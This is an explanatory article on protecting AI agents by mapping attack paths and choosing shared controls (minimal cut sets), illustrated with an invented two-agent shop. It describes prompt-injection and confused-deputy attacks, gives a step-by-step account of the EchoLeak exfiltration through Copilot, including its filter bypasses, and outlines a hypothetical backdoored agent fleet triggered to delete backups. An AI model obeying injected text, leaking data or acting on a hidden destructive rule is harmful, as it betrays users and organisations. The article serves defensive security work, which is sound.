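# Selecting shared control points that block multiple attack paths to AI agents

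## AI agents, their attack paths and the places where the paths meet

Selecting shared control points is a way to defend AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. An attacker can usually reach an agent by several routes, through what its users write, the documents it looks up, and the permissions that people or other agents give it. These routes tend to pass through the same few places before an attack does any harm, so a defender who finds those places can restrict several routes with one protection. Guessing where they are may lead a defender to guard one route heavily and leave another open.

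### How an agent works

There is no settled definition of "agent". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from an industry body, loosely defines an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, instead lists an agent's parts, which are at least one generative model and the scaffolding software that gives the model tools. Engineers also call this software the harness. An agent, then, is a language model that has tools and acts in repeated steps towards a goal, and the harness is the ordinary software around it.

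A language model on its own only produces text. The harness assembles the model's input from the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far, and then inspects the output. Sometimes the output is a tool call, a request that the harness run a function such as sending an email or issuing a refund. The harness runs the function, using credentials that it holds, and adds the result to the model's next input. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents by Dehghantanha and Sajad Homayoun (2026), describes this cycle as plan, select a tool, execute, update the state. It repeats until the agent meets the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Whether a requested action happens therefore depends on the harness, which is software that an engineer can read and change. This is why the Frontier Model Forum calls the harness a "natural control point".

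Most working agents also have other parts, such as retrieval, memory and handoffs. Retrieval lets an agent look things up. A component turns the query into a list of numbers, searches an index for passages whose numbers are close to it, and pastes those passages into the model's input. The search selects passages by their relevance to the query, regardless of who wrote them, unless someone has added a check. Memory keeps information for later use. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) distinguishes the current conversation, a store that lasts for one session, a store that lasts across sessions, and learned habits of tool use. Text in the store that lasts across sessions can influence an unrelated task weeks later. In a handoff, one agent passes a task to another, often as a message in plain English.

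Retrieved passages, tool results, old memories and messages from other agents all end up in the same text as the operator's instructions. According to Chu, an agent should trust the developer most, then the operator, then the user, and lastly the environment, meaning whatever comes back from tools and documents. Chu says most implementations still implicitly give the environment high trust.

### Prompt injection

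An attacker can exploit that misplaced trust with text alone. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that the model treats as an instruction. It is direct when the attacker types it to the agent as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content that the agent reads.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which text entered in a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by ensuring that the database engine never interprets the user's text as a command, whatever it contains. David C argues that language models have no equivalent,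 because a model has no separate channels for commands and data and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, accepts that models trained to rank instructions by their source propose fewer unauthorised actions. But training only lowers the probability of such actions, and an attacker can keep trying. A cautious designer therefore assumes that some injections will work and considers how much damage they could do. David C puts the maximum damage at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

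### Delegated authority and the confused deputy

The tools' permissions determine what they can do. Delegated authority is permission to act that a user or another agent gives an agent, usually as a credential or task. A manager who connects an agent to the company mailbox delegates authority, and so does a clerk who tells an agent to "triage these tickets".

The clerk's version is awkward, as Surapani and colleagues point out. It states a goal but not which operations the agent may use, on which records, with which recipients or for how long, so no software can check an action against it. The credential doesn't fill this gap either, because a permission such as "read files" covers an operation but contains no information about the task that was supposed to justify it.

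Computer security named this problem decades before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and its own permissions, but it had no way to specify which it was using for each file.

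*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states the condition for agents in symbols. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. The agent is a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

An employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work, so it answers.

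Under this formula, the obvious remedy is to check the user's permission instead of the agent's, which resolves the salary case. The check doesn't help when the user is entitled to everything the agent does and the attacker is someone else, who wrote a document the agent read during the task. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) covers this case with a broader definition, in which injected content steers an agent with legitimate authority towards an attacker's goal. Most of the attacks that matter for shared controls fit only the broader definition.

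### Vulnerabilities, control points and controls

NIST's security glossary defines a *vulnerability* as any weakness in a system, its procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the reporting of security flaws, defines it by effect, as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows somebody to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. The CERT/CC definition suits agents better because it counts design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes, so a vulnerability can exist even when every component works as its makers intended.

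A control point is a place in the system where a defender can observe and stop a step. A control is what the defender puts there, such as a rule, a filter or a human approver. For example, a refund function that pays out on any request with a valid credential has a vulnerability because it doesn't compare the request with a real order. The moment after the model requests the refund and before the harness runs it is a control point, even if nobody uses it. A rule that refuses any refund larger than the customer's payment is a control.

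An attack path is a sequence of steps, each enabling the next, that leads from something an attacker controls to a harmful outcome. A shared control point is one that lies on two or more attack paths.

Published advice tends to recommend controls everywhere. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends them at all points where information enters or leaves the system, with strict boundaries on handoffs between agents. This is a sound long-term goal, but it gives little help to a team that can add only three controls this quarter and has to choose which ones.

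### Three families of route

Attack paths against agents fall into three broad families, according to how the attacker gets a grip on the agent's actions.

In the prompt-to-tool family, the attacker asks the agent directly to take a harmful action. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives an agent broad write access to company devices so it can install software patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group tells the agent to apply the security patch on all devices and clean up the firewall logs. The model produces tool calls for both tasks, and the agent's permissions allow both, so the logs are deleted. The request needed no clever wording because nothing between it and the deletion checked who was asking.

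In the retrieval-to-action family, the attacker needs no contact with the agent. Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. Its user asks it to find some popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's README (the file that introduces the project) telling any AI that reads it to download and run a certain program. When the assistant picks that project and opens the README, the line enters the model's input, the model requests the command, and the harness runs it. The attacker may have planted the line days earlier, which makes its connection to the command hard to spot afterwards.

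Delegated-authority attack paths use a permission beyond what the person who gave it intended. Surapani and colleagues trace one such path through two agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which is a read-only task. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, but the read-only restriction is lost in the handoff. The finance agent then calls the payment service with a valid credential. The service can confirm the caller's identity but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) attributes the weakness to implicit trust, where an agent with high privileges may accept a message from one with low privileges without verifying the authority behind it.

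Aaron Costello of AppOmni, a security company, tested ServiceNow's Now Assist, a commercial platform for workplace agents, and showed that an attack could pass from one agent to another. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI agents can be tricked* (2025) covered the test that November. Costello filed a support ticket from an account with few privileges and put instructions in its description. When an administrator ran a harmless ticket-sorting agent on the ticket, the agent recruited a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a ticket that Costello's account could not open into one that it could open. The platform's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation.

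AppOmni sells monitoring for this kind of problem, and Costello chose which agents to deploy, so the test shows that the route works but not how often attackers use it. The test is also relevant to the formula for the confused deputy. A check on the user's permissions would have allowed every step, because the agents ran with the privileges of the administrator who had started the task, and that administrator was allowed to read both tickets.

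Defences are least proven in this family. Dehghantanha grades the literature from A (peer-reviewed work with reproducible materials or formal proofs) to D (industry reports). The evidence on attacks through tools and retrieval is mostly grade A or B, while the evidence on defences for systems of several agents is mostly grade C (preprints).

### A shop with two agents

The three families overlap in practice, as an invented example shows. An online shop runs a support agent that reads tickets written by customers, looks up customer records, and searches a knowledge base of help articles that suppliers can edit. The agent can send email but cannot make payments. When a refund is due, it hands the case to a payments agent, which holds a finance credential and looks up each product's refund terms in the same knowledge base.

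There are five attack paths.

| Path | Where the attacker writes | What happens next | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Ticket | Support agent sends an email | A customer record leaks |
| P2 | Knowledge-base article | Support agent sends an email | A customer record leaks |
| P3 | Ticket | Support agent hands off to payments agent | A false refund |
| P4 | Knowledge-base article | Support agent hands off to payments agent | A false refund |
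| P5 | Knowledge-base article | Payments agent reads the article itself | A false refund |

On P1, the attacker files a complaint about a late parcel and adds an instruction, written to look like shop procedure, for the agent to email another customer's record to an outside address. On P2, the same instruction is in an article about kettles and has no effect until an innocent customer asks about a kettle. On P3, the ticket contains a claim that a manager has already approved a large refund, and the support agent repeats it as a fact about the order when summarising the case for the payments agent. On P4, the same claim is in an article instead of a ticket.

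A hurried defender could easily overlook P5. A customer asks for a refund they are owed. The support agent correctly passes the request to the payments agent, which opens an article to check the terms. The article contains an instruction to pay a larger sum to a different account. The handoff contains nothing false, so a perfect check on handoffs would stop P3 and P4 but not P5.

A popular rule of thumb among practitioners is to avoid the "lethal trifecta", which the Frontier Model Forum describes as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, all in one agent. The shop's support agent has all three, and removing any one of them would close P1 and P2. The shop could still lose money through P3, P4 and P5, because a false refund does not require sending private data outside the shop.

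But the paths cross in several places. P1 and P2 both need the outgoing email. Three of the five start in the knowledge base, and three end in a call to the refund function, though not the same three. The support agent's model lies on every path except P5. None of these places lies on all five paths, so the shop needs a combination of controls, and it has limited money and limited tolerance for refunds that get stuck. Security engineers approach this kind of problem by drawing the routes as an attack graph and looking for cut sets, which are sets of conditions whose removal breaks every path in the model. The shop needs to find a few controls that would break all five paths, and a way to check that they have.

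## Mapping the attack paths through an agent system

The shop's five paths came from careful thought about one small system. A larger system needs a more methodical search, which an attack graph provides. Security engineers write down facts about the system and rules for what an attacker can do given those facts, and a program works out everything that follows from them.

### Facts, rules and goals

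Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, built such graphs for company networks. A primitive fact describes how someone has set up the system, for example that a web server accepts connections from the internet. A derived fact is something the attacker can achieve, and the attacker's final goal is one of these. Rules connect the two. A rule has a list of preconditions c and a result g, and it applies only when all the preconditions hold:

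c₁ AND c₂ AND … AND cₙ ⇒ g

A rule's preconditions combine by AND because all of them must hold. Several rules may lead to the same result, and these combine by OR because any one of them is enough.

In Ou and colleagues' example, an attacker breaks into a company's web server and wants to change files on its file server. The attacker can exploit a bug in the file-sharing software or take advantage of a careless sharing setting, but both routes require access to the web server first. Once the attacker can change the files, they plant a malicious program among them and wait for somebody at a workstation to run it.

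Older tools stored the state of the whole network in every node of the graph. When Ou and colleagues tried one on 10 machines with five vulnerabilities each, it ran for about 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges. Each node in their own graph holds one statement, so the graph's size grows at most with the square of the number of machines. They built graphs for 1,000 machines on a desktop computer with 1 GB of memory. The number of paths through such a graph can still grow exponentially. An earlier version of their software listed paths one at a time and had this problem on a real network of 20 machines.

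Here, an attacker "steers" an agent when text the attacker wrote changes what the agent does, whether that text is an instruction or a false claim.

- The attacker steers the support agent if (the attacker can write tickets AND the support agent reads tickets) OR (the attacker can edit articles AND the support agent reads articles).
- The attacker steers the payments agent if (the attacker steers the support agent AND the support agent hands over cases) OR (the attacker can edit articles AND the payments agent reads articles).
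- A customer record leaks if the attacker steers the support agent AND that agent can read records AND it can email outside addresses.
- The shop pays a false refund if the attacker steers the payments agent AND that agent can call the refund function.

These lines contain six rules, because each OR joins two. There are two ways to steer the support agent, which give P1 and P2 for the leak, and three ways to steer the payments agent, which give P3, P4 and P5 for the refund. Finding P5 requires only recording that the payments agent reads articles. If the support agent also started reading suppliers' web pages, the shop would add one rule, and the number of paths would rise from five to seven.

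### ATAG and the trip planner

*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to systems of several agents. It extends MulVAL, the open-source program used to produce Ou and colleagues' graphs. MulVAL takes facts and rules written in Datalog, a small logic language. ATAG adds facts about which agents take the user's input, which produce the final output, what tools each agent has, which agents pass data to each other directly or through a shared store, and which exchange data with the internet. Other facts identify each agent's language model, that model's known weaknesses, and any guardrail the agent lacks, such as input sanitisation (cleaning text before the model reads it).

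One of the two test cases is a trip planner with three agents that run in sequence. A city-selection agent extracts the destination and dates from the user's request, a research agent collects information from the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. The attacker adds a line to the request that tells the planner to prefer a particular travel blog. The city-selection agent passes this preference to the research agent, which opens the blog, where hidden text praises a bar the attacker chose. The itinerary agent then sends the traveller to that bar.

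ATAG derives this attack with three rules.

1. An agent is vulnerable to prompt injection if it takes the user's input, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious links, and it lacks input sanitisation. The city-selection agent meets these conditions.
2. An agent is vulnerable to excessive agency, meaning that it can be led beyond its job, if it receives data from an agent that is vulnerable to prompt injection, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious outside interactions, and it can reach the internet. This describes the research agent.
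3. An agent is vulnerable to misinformation if it produces the final output, receives data from an agent that is vulnerable to excessive agency, and runs on a model with a recorded weakness to crafted content. This describes the itinerary agent.

ATAG lists the paths by starting from each rule that depends only on primitive facts. It then adds the rule that uses the latest result as a precondition, and if several rules use that result, it copies the path for each one. The trip planner has only one path because only one rule leads to each result.

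### A missing rule makes a weak control look sufficient

Everything in that graph depends on the city-selection agent's missing sanitisation, so adding sanitisation empties the graph. A defender could reasonably conclude that one filter on users' requests makes the planner safe.

But the research agent reads web pages on every ordinary request. A malicious page that ranks well in a search for restaurants in Palermo would reach it even if the user's request were harmless. Gandhi and colleagues' description of the planner includes a fact for data arriving from the internet at the research agent, but none of the three rules uses it. The graph lacks a rule such as "an agent is vulnerable to excessive agency if it reads web pages and its model may follow instructions in them". With that rule, the graph would contain two routes to the bad itinerary, and the filter on requests would close only one.

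The other case, an assistant that answers email, has the same gap. The attacker only writes emails, but the rule for a malicious email reaching the agent that fetches mail requires the orchestrator, which takes the user's request, to be already vulnerable to prompt injection. A filter on what users type to the orchestrator would therefore delete the attack from the graph without removing the malicious email.

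Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. They had devised those attacks themselves and wrote rules to match, so the result shows that the notation can express a known attack, not that it can find an unknown one. They note that users can add further rules, but *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) points out that adapting the facts and rules to a new domain still takes substantial engineering work.

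A spelling mistake can hide an attack. The printed facts for the trip planner shorten some agents' names, perhaps to fit the column, so the research agent appears under two spellings. Datalog would treat them as different agents, and anyone who typed in the facts as printed would get no attack path. An empty graph could therefore mean either that the system is safe or that the model of it is broken. A sensible precaution is to enter an attack that is known to work and check that it appears in the graph.

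The recorded weaknesses raise a similar difficulty. They come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues started because no standard one existed for language models. The database began with 44 records on 37 model versions, taken from three papers and their own experiments, so at least 30 versions had only one record each. MulVAL derives nothing from a fact that nobody has entered, so a new model with no records appears to have no weaknesses. Dehghantanha recommends the opposite assumption, that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A defender who adopts this assumption can drop the weakness facts from the rules. The graph then depends on how the system is connected and remains valid when the model changes.

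### Why the risk scores mislead

ATAG also ranks paths by risk. Its main ingredient is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that reach the attacker's goal. For each rule r, ATAG multiplies the scores of the preconditions together and then by a score w for the rule itself. Where several rules lead to the same result, it keeps the highest:

score(g) = max over rules r of [ w(r) × product of the scores of r's preconditions ]

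The multiplication treats the steps as independent. If each of three steps succeeds 64% of the time, the rate in ATAG's database for one data-theft attack on a Llama 3 model, the product is 0.64³, or about 0.26. But every agent in both test cases runs the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so wording that works at one step may well work at another. If the three steps always succeeded or failed together, the whole attack would succeed 64% of the time.

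Keeping only the highest score causes a separate error. Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, describe an attacker who must first complete one step and can then choose among five exploits, each of which works half the time. The attacker who tries them all succeeds with probability

0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 0.48.

Treating the five paths as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76, which is too high because it counts the shared first step five times. ATAG's arithmetic would avoid that mistake but would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, as if the attacker tried only one exploit.

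ATAG's inputs are doubtful too, because its database puts figures from several papers side by side. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent systems, that studies count different events as "attack success rate", so readers cannot compare or combine their figures unless the definitions match. ATAG's graphs can still help a defender find routes, but its scores are weak grounds for leaving one of those routes open.

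### Two maps from the research literature

Defenders who don't want to write Datalog can draw a simpler map, such as Dehghantanha's causal threat graph. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and an arrow between two nodes means that a compromise of the first leads to a compromise of the second. Labels on the arrows give the attacker's technique and its requirements, and the graph marks arrows that a defence could block. For example, an attacker's web page leads to a malicious tool command through indirect prompt injection, and the command leads to an altered file when the harness runs it.

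The drawing is easy to discuss in a meeting, but each arrow has only one starting point. The shop's leak requires access to both customer records and outgoing email, so one of them has to go in a label, where a reader may miss it.

Dehghantanha uses the graph to define a measure called privilege escalation distance, the smallest number of arrows between any untrusted input and any privileged action. With U for the untrusted inputs and Π for the privileged actions,

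PED = min over u in U and π in Π of dist(u, π).

A longer distance is supposed to mean more barriers. The shop's distance is two, because an article can influence the payments agent, which can issue a refund. Adding a check to the handoff between the agents would lengthen P3 and P4 but leave the distance at two, because P5 doesn't use the handoff. The measure also counts every arrow equally, so a weak filter increases the distance as much as a human approver does.

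Dehghantanha also describes five reference paths. The easiest to overlook is the cross-tool pivot, in which an attacker uses one tool to set up an attack through another. For example, a code-execution tool writes a file that a file reader later loads, and each step looks harmless when examined alone.

Yang and colleagues mapped attack paths by sorting published attacks, and found eight paths that recur. They traced each attack from the attacker's position, through the interfaces it crossed, to the resulting system failure. The attacker may control outside content, use the system as an ordinary user, control one of the agents, or control shared infrastructure such as a message router. The interfaces are the points where the system takes in something from outside, passes a message, writes to stored state, uses authority, makes a group decision, or monitors itself. There are seven kinds of failure,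 including leaks between agents and authority that spreads further than anyone intended.

| Path | What happens |
|---|---|
| Admission and composition | Pieces of text that look harmless separately become harmful when the system combines them |
| Propagation and persistence | A compromise spreads between agents or stays in memory |
| Routing and roles | The attacker changes who talks to whom, or rewrites messages on the way |
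| Coordination | Colluding or persuasive agents distort a group decision |
| Steering by peers or stored state | Other agents or old data pull an agent away from its authorised goal |
| Leakage between agents | Information reaches an agent or observer with no right to it |
| Delegation | A request gains authority as agents hand it on |
| Shared resources | One attack degrades the service for every agent |

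The survey found little direct evidence for steering and shared resources. It also can't rank the others by how often attackers use them, because it counts research, and a laboratory demonstration doesn't establish that a failure is common.

The shop's P4 fits the scheme well. Outside content enters through an article, reaches the payments agent in a message and leads to an unintended use of authority. P5 is a poor fit because the payments agent reads the poisoned article itself and would make the same mistake if it worked alone. Yang and colleagues count a failure as a multi-agent effect only when interaction between agents changes the outcome or the property at stake depends on that interaction. A defender who used their eight paths as a complete checklist could therefore miss P5. The list is more useful for finding missing rules, since the defender can check whether the graph has any rule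 that could produce each path.

### Loops, memory and tools chosen at run time

Agents have many more possible paths than their diagrams show. Tool results become part of the model's next input, so any tool that returns text an attacker can write may influence the next call. With five such tools and six steps, there are 5⁶ (15,625) sequences of calls.

A logical attack graph can handle this because it needs to record only that the attacker can steer the agent, whichever call made that possible. The graph can still contain cycles. On an ordinary network, an attacker who controls a machine can change its files, and one who can change its files can plant a program that gives them control of the machine. MulVAL stores results it has already derived, so it doesn't run forever, but the cycle remains in the graph. Ou and colleagues show that deleting every backward arrow could also delete a genuine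 path. Dehghantanha's map allows no cycles, so whoever draws it has to unroll the agent's loop and decide how many turns to show.

Memory allows the steps of an attack to happen at different times, so the map needs to include who can cause a write to each persistent store and who reads from it. ATAG covers part of this by recording whether data travels through short-term memory, long-term memory or a direct connection. However, the rules for its two test cases don't use this distinction, so an instruction that lasts for months produces the same graph as one that disappears when the task ends. Yang and colleagues add that removing the original malicious text doesn't remove its copies, which may remain in memories, files or new agents that the compromised agent started.

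Some agents can also install software, connect to new services or create other agents during a task, so a graph drawn beforehand may be out of date before the task ends. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking changes in membership, communication, stored state and reachable authority while the system runs. A team that can't do this can instead include every tool the harness permits, not just those a typical task uses. The graph will then contain some paths that never occur in practice, but that is safer than omitting one that does. If the harness doesn't limit which tools an agent can use, no finite list can cover them all, and the team has to restrict the tools before it can finish the map.

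### What a defender needs to write down

The quality of any of these maps depends on the inventory it is built from. ATAG's facts overlap a good deal with the configuration details that Yang and colleagues list, and together they suggest most of what to record. The shop's inventory would look like this.

| What to record | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Outcomes to prevent | A leaked customer record; a false refund |
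| Text that each model reads, and who can write it | Tickets, by customers; articles, by suppliers |
| Tools, with their credentials and reach | Support agent reads records and emails any address; payments agent issues refunds with a finance credential |
| Handoffs, and what they carry | A case summary in plain English, with no record of who supplied each claim |
| Stores that outlast a task | The knowledge base |
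| What can change during a task | Nothing; both agents have fixed tools |
| Software that acts on the output | The mail server and the payment service |
| Existing checks, and what each can observe | None yet |

The row on software that acts on an agent's output is easy to leave out because that software isn't part of the agent. ATAG, for instance, classifies an agent's final output as either text or an action. A well-documented flaw in a commercial product shows why that distinction can fail.

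### EchoLeak, step by step

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study that relies heavily on that account, reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Microsoft reported no affected customers.

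The attack began with an email that got past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A better classifier might have stopped this email, but Ravia doubts that detection could be dependable, because injected instructions look so much like ordinary correspondence and good training examples are scarce. Keeping outside email out of Copilot's searches would have blocked the attack regardless of the wording. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly introduced a similar option, though it makes Copilot ignore some mail that employees would want it to use.

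The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot's search selected it. Aim Labs had made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many common workplace topics. Copilot then put the stranger's text into the model's input together with internal material. The text included instructions to find the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem. Copilot could have blocked the path here by never combining outside text with internal documents. Reddy and Gujral also suggest labelling outside text and instructing the model to ignore any commands in it, but that only works if the model complies.

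Next, the model wrote the stolen information into a web address and included the address in its answer. Copilot had a filter that removed links to outside sites when they were written in the usual way, but it missed an alternative form. A filter that covered every form would have stopped the attack, as would a rule against showing outside addresses.

The address was formatted as an image, and browsers load images automatically, so the employee didn't need to click on anything. A policy let the page load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and it relayed the data to the attacker's server. Microsoft could have stopped this by disabling automatic images in answers or by making the service refuse unfamiliar addresses. The email had also told Copilot never to refer to it, so the employee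 would have seen no sign of where the attack came from.

Copilot only produced text, which the employee's browser then turned into a request. A map that stopped at the agent's output would have shown an answer on the employee's screen but no leak. Ravia also believes that no setting available to customers could have prevented the attack, so a map should show who can change each place on it.

Willison (2025) reads EchoLeak as another case of the lethal trifecta. That explains why the attack was possible, but a defender also needs to know where data can leave the system. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares EchoLeak with ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. In ShadowLeak, a crafted email led the agent to visit the attacker's address from the provider's servers, so a control in the user's browser could not have blocked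 the request, and the organisation's own monitoring might have recorded nothing. The same analysis reports different severity scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

Aim Labs found three versions of the final stage. In the simplest, the employee had to click a link. Another sent the image request through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, and worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. The third used Teams and required neither action. Fixing Teams alone would have left the other two open. All three depended on Copilot retrieving the outside email and on the filter missing the link, so a control at either point could have stopped them all.

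## Conditions that several paths share, and minimal cut sets

A single control in either of two places would have protected Copilot against every version of EchoLeak. Defenders usually have to combine controls that each stop only some of the paths, and they can easily pick a combination that looks thorough but leaves one path open. Basic logic is enough to tell which combinations block every path.

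### Paths as lists of conditions

The ANDs and ORs of an attack graph can also describe whole paths. P1, the leak that starts with a ticket, has four conditions:

P1 = (the attacker can write tickets) AND (the support agent acts on what the ticket tells it) AND (the agent can read other customers' records) AND (the agent can email those records to the attacker)

Logicians call this a conjunction. Each condition is necessary for the path, so a defender who makes any one of them false has closed it. The attack as a whole is a disjunction of the paths:

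attack = P1 OR P2 OR P3 OR P4 OR P5

The defender therefore has to make at least one condition false on every path. A condition that several paths share is especially useful, because making it false closes all of those paths.

A condition is necessary only for a particular harm. *Agent Name Collision Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists five conditions for an attack in which a rogue agent takes a trusted agent's name and receives its work. Both agents must be registered in the same place, the attacker must control the rogue's name, the system must resolve the clash in the rogue's favour, something must pick the agent by name, and the trusted agent must have access or authority that the rogue lacks. If callers send work to a fixed address instead of a name, the attack cannot happen. Giving both agents the same access and authority prevents the theft of data and authority, but the rogue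 can still do the work badly or not do it.

### Cut sets and hitting sets

A cut set is a set of conditions whose removal breaks every path in the model. It is minimal if restoring any one of them would reopen at least one path. A minimal cut set isn't necessarily the smallest, since a set of three conditions can be minimal even when a different set of two also breaks every path.

To find the cut sets, a defender can list, for each path, the controls that would close it. A set of controls closes every path exactly when it includes at least one control from each list. Such a set is called a hitting set of those lists.

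In mathematics, the complete answer is called the "blocker" of a family of sets, meaning all the minimal sets that share at least one element with every set in the family. *Trust a Few* (2026) uses the blocker to find the weakest assumptions that keep a security protocol safe. There is a single best answer exactly when every minimal attack has only one remedy, and otherwise the defender has to choose between remedies.

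The method assumes that each control on a list can close the path by itself. Suppose the shop labels all text from suppliers and also makes the refund function reject requests that carry the label. Neither measure works alone, so neither would appear on any list, and the defender would wrongly conclude that nothing closes the path. *Trust a Few* contains a formal version of this warning. The simplest remedy is to count such a pair as one control.

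Here a cut set is always something the defender removes, whereas in reliability engineering the term refers to what the attacker compromises. In *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025), for example, a minimal cut set is a smallest combination of components whose compromise achieves the attack, such as a cloud supplier together with an authentication service. By that usage, the conditions of P1 would be a cut set.

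### Five controls for the shop

The shop is considering five controls.

| Control | What it does | Paths it closes |
|---|---|---|
| a | Filters tickets for instructions and false claims | P1, P3 |
| b | Requires staff to approve edits to the knowledge base | P2, P4, P5 |
| c | Lets a customer's data go only to approved recipients for that customer | P1, P2 |
| d | Checks claims in the handoff before the payments agent reads them | P3, P4 |
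| e | Refuses a refund unless a real order shows that the sum is owed, and pays it only to the account that paid | P3, P4, P5 |

A single list of approved addresses would not be enough for c if it included every customer, because the attacker who files the ticket may well be one. Similarly, e has to check the account as well as the amount, or an attacker could still use P5 to redirect a refund that the shop owes.

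For now, suppose that each control works perfectly. Turning the table round gives the list for each path:

P1: {a, c}
P2: {b, c}
P3: {a, d, e}
P4: {b, d, e}
P5: {b, e}

Blocking P1 requires a or c, and blocking P2 requires b or c. The shop can block both with c alone, but without c it needs both a and b. Choosing a and b blocks all five paths, because a also blocks P3 and b also blocks P4 and P5. So {a, b} is a cut set, and it is minimal because a alone leaves P2 open and b alone leaves P1 open.

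If the shop chooses c, P3, P4 and P5 remain open. Adding e closes all three, which gives {c, e}. Without e, only b can close P5. Adding b also closes P4, leaving P3, which either a or d can close. Adding a gives {a, b, c}, which isn't minimal because {a, b} already closes every path. Adding d gives {b, c, d}. The shop's minimal cut sets are therefore exactly {a, b}, {c, e} and {b, c, d}.

Controls b and e close the most paths, three each, but together they leave P1 open, so choosing the top two by path count would have failed. The set {b, c, d} has an extra control, but it might still be the best choice if its controls are cheap.

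P4 does not affect the result, because every control that closes P5 also closes P4. If the shop had overlooked P5, though, {c, d} would have looked like a cut set, since c closes P1 and P2 while d closes P3 and P4. The shop would have installed a recipient check and a handoff check, confirmed that every path on its map was closed, and kept losing money through a poisoned article.

### Which cuts a defender can enforce

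The table leaves out one condition that all five paths share, which is that a model acts on something the attacker wrote. In theory, that condition is a cut set by itself, but the shop can't rely on blocking it because nobody knows how to build a useful model that never acts on what an attacker wrote.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, by Satoshi Matsuoka of the RIKEN Center for Computational Science in Japan, describes the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the paper's scenario, an organisation runs the same agent on many machines. The agents behave normally for months, but they carry a hidden rule to delete every repository and backup they can reach when a certain message arrives. Matsuoka calls this "Order 66", after the order in *Star Wars* that turns a trusted army against those it protected.

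Any version of the attack needs six core conditions:

- The hidden rule is present.
- It survives until the attacker needs it.
- Something activates it.
- The harness grants the agent a destructive action.
- Something valuable lies within reach of that action.
- Detection, containment and recovery fail to limit the damage.

The attack also has to reach many agents, which it can do by three routes. The rule can ship inside a model or add-on that the agents all install. They can pick it up later from a shared memory or a retrieved document. Or an infected agent can pass it to others, as a computer worm does. This last route needs no central broadcast, but on the first two the activating message must reach many agents.

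shipped = core AND tampered release AND broadcast
seeded = core AND poisoned memory AND broadcast
worm = core AND spread between agents

Each core condition is a minimal cut set on its own because every route needs it. A defender who can't remove any of them has to stop the attack from reaching the fleet, and Matsuoka proves that there are only two minimal ways to do this: {broadcast, spread between agents} and {tampered release, poisoned memory, spread between agents}. Both sets include spread between agents because the worm can't reach the fleet any other way. The other two routes both need the broadcast, so removing it blocks them. If the broadcast stays, the defender has to block tampered releases and poisoned memory separately.

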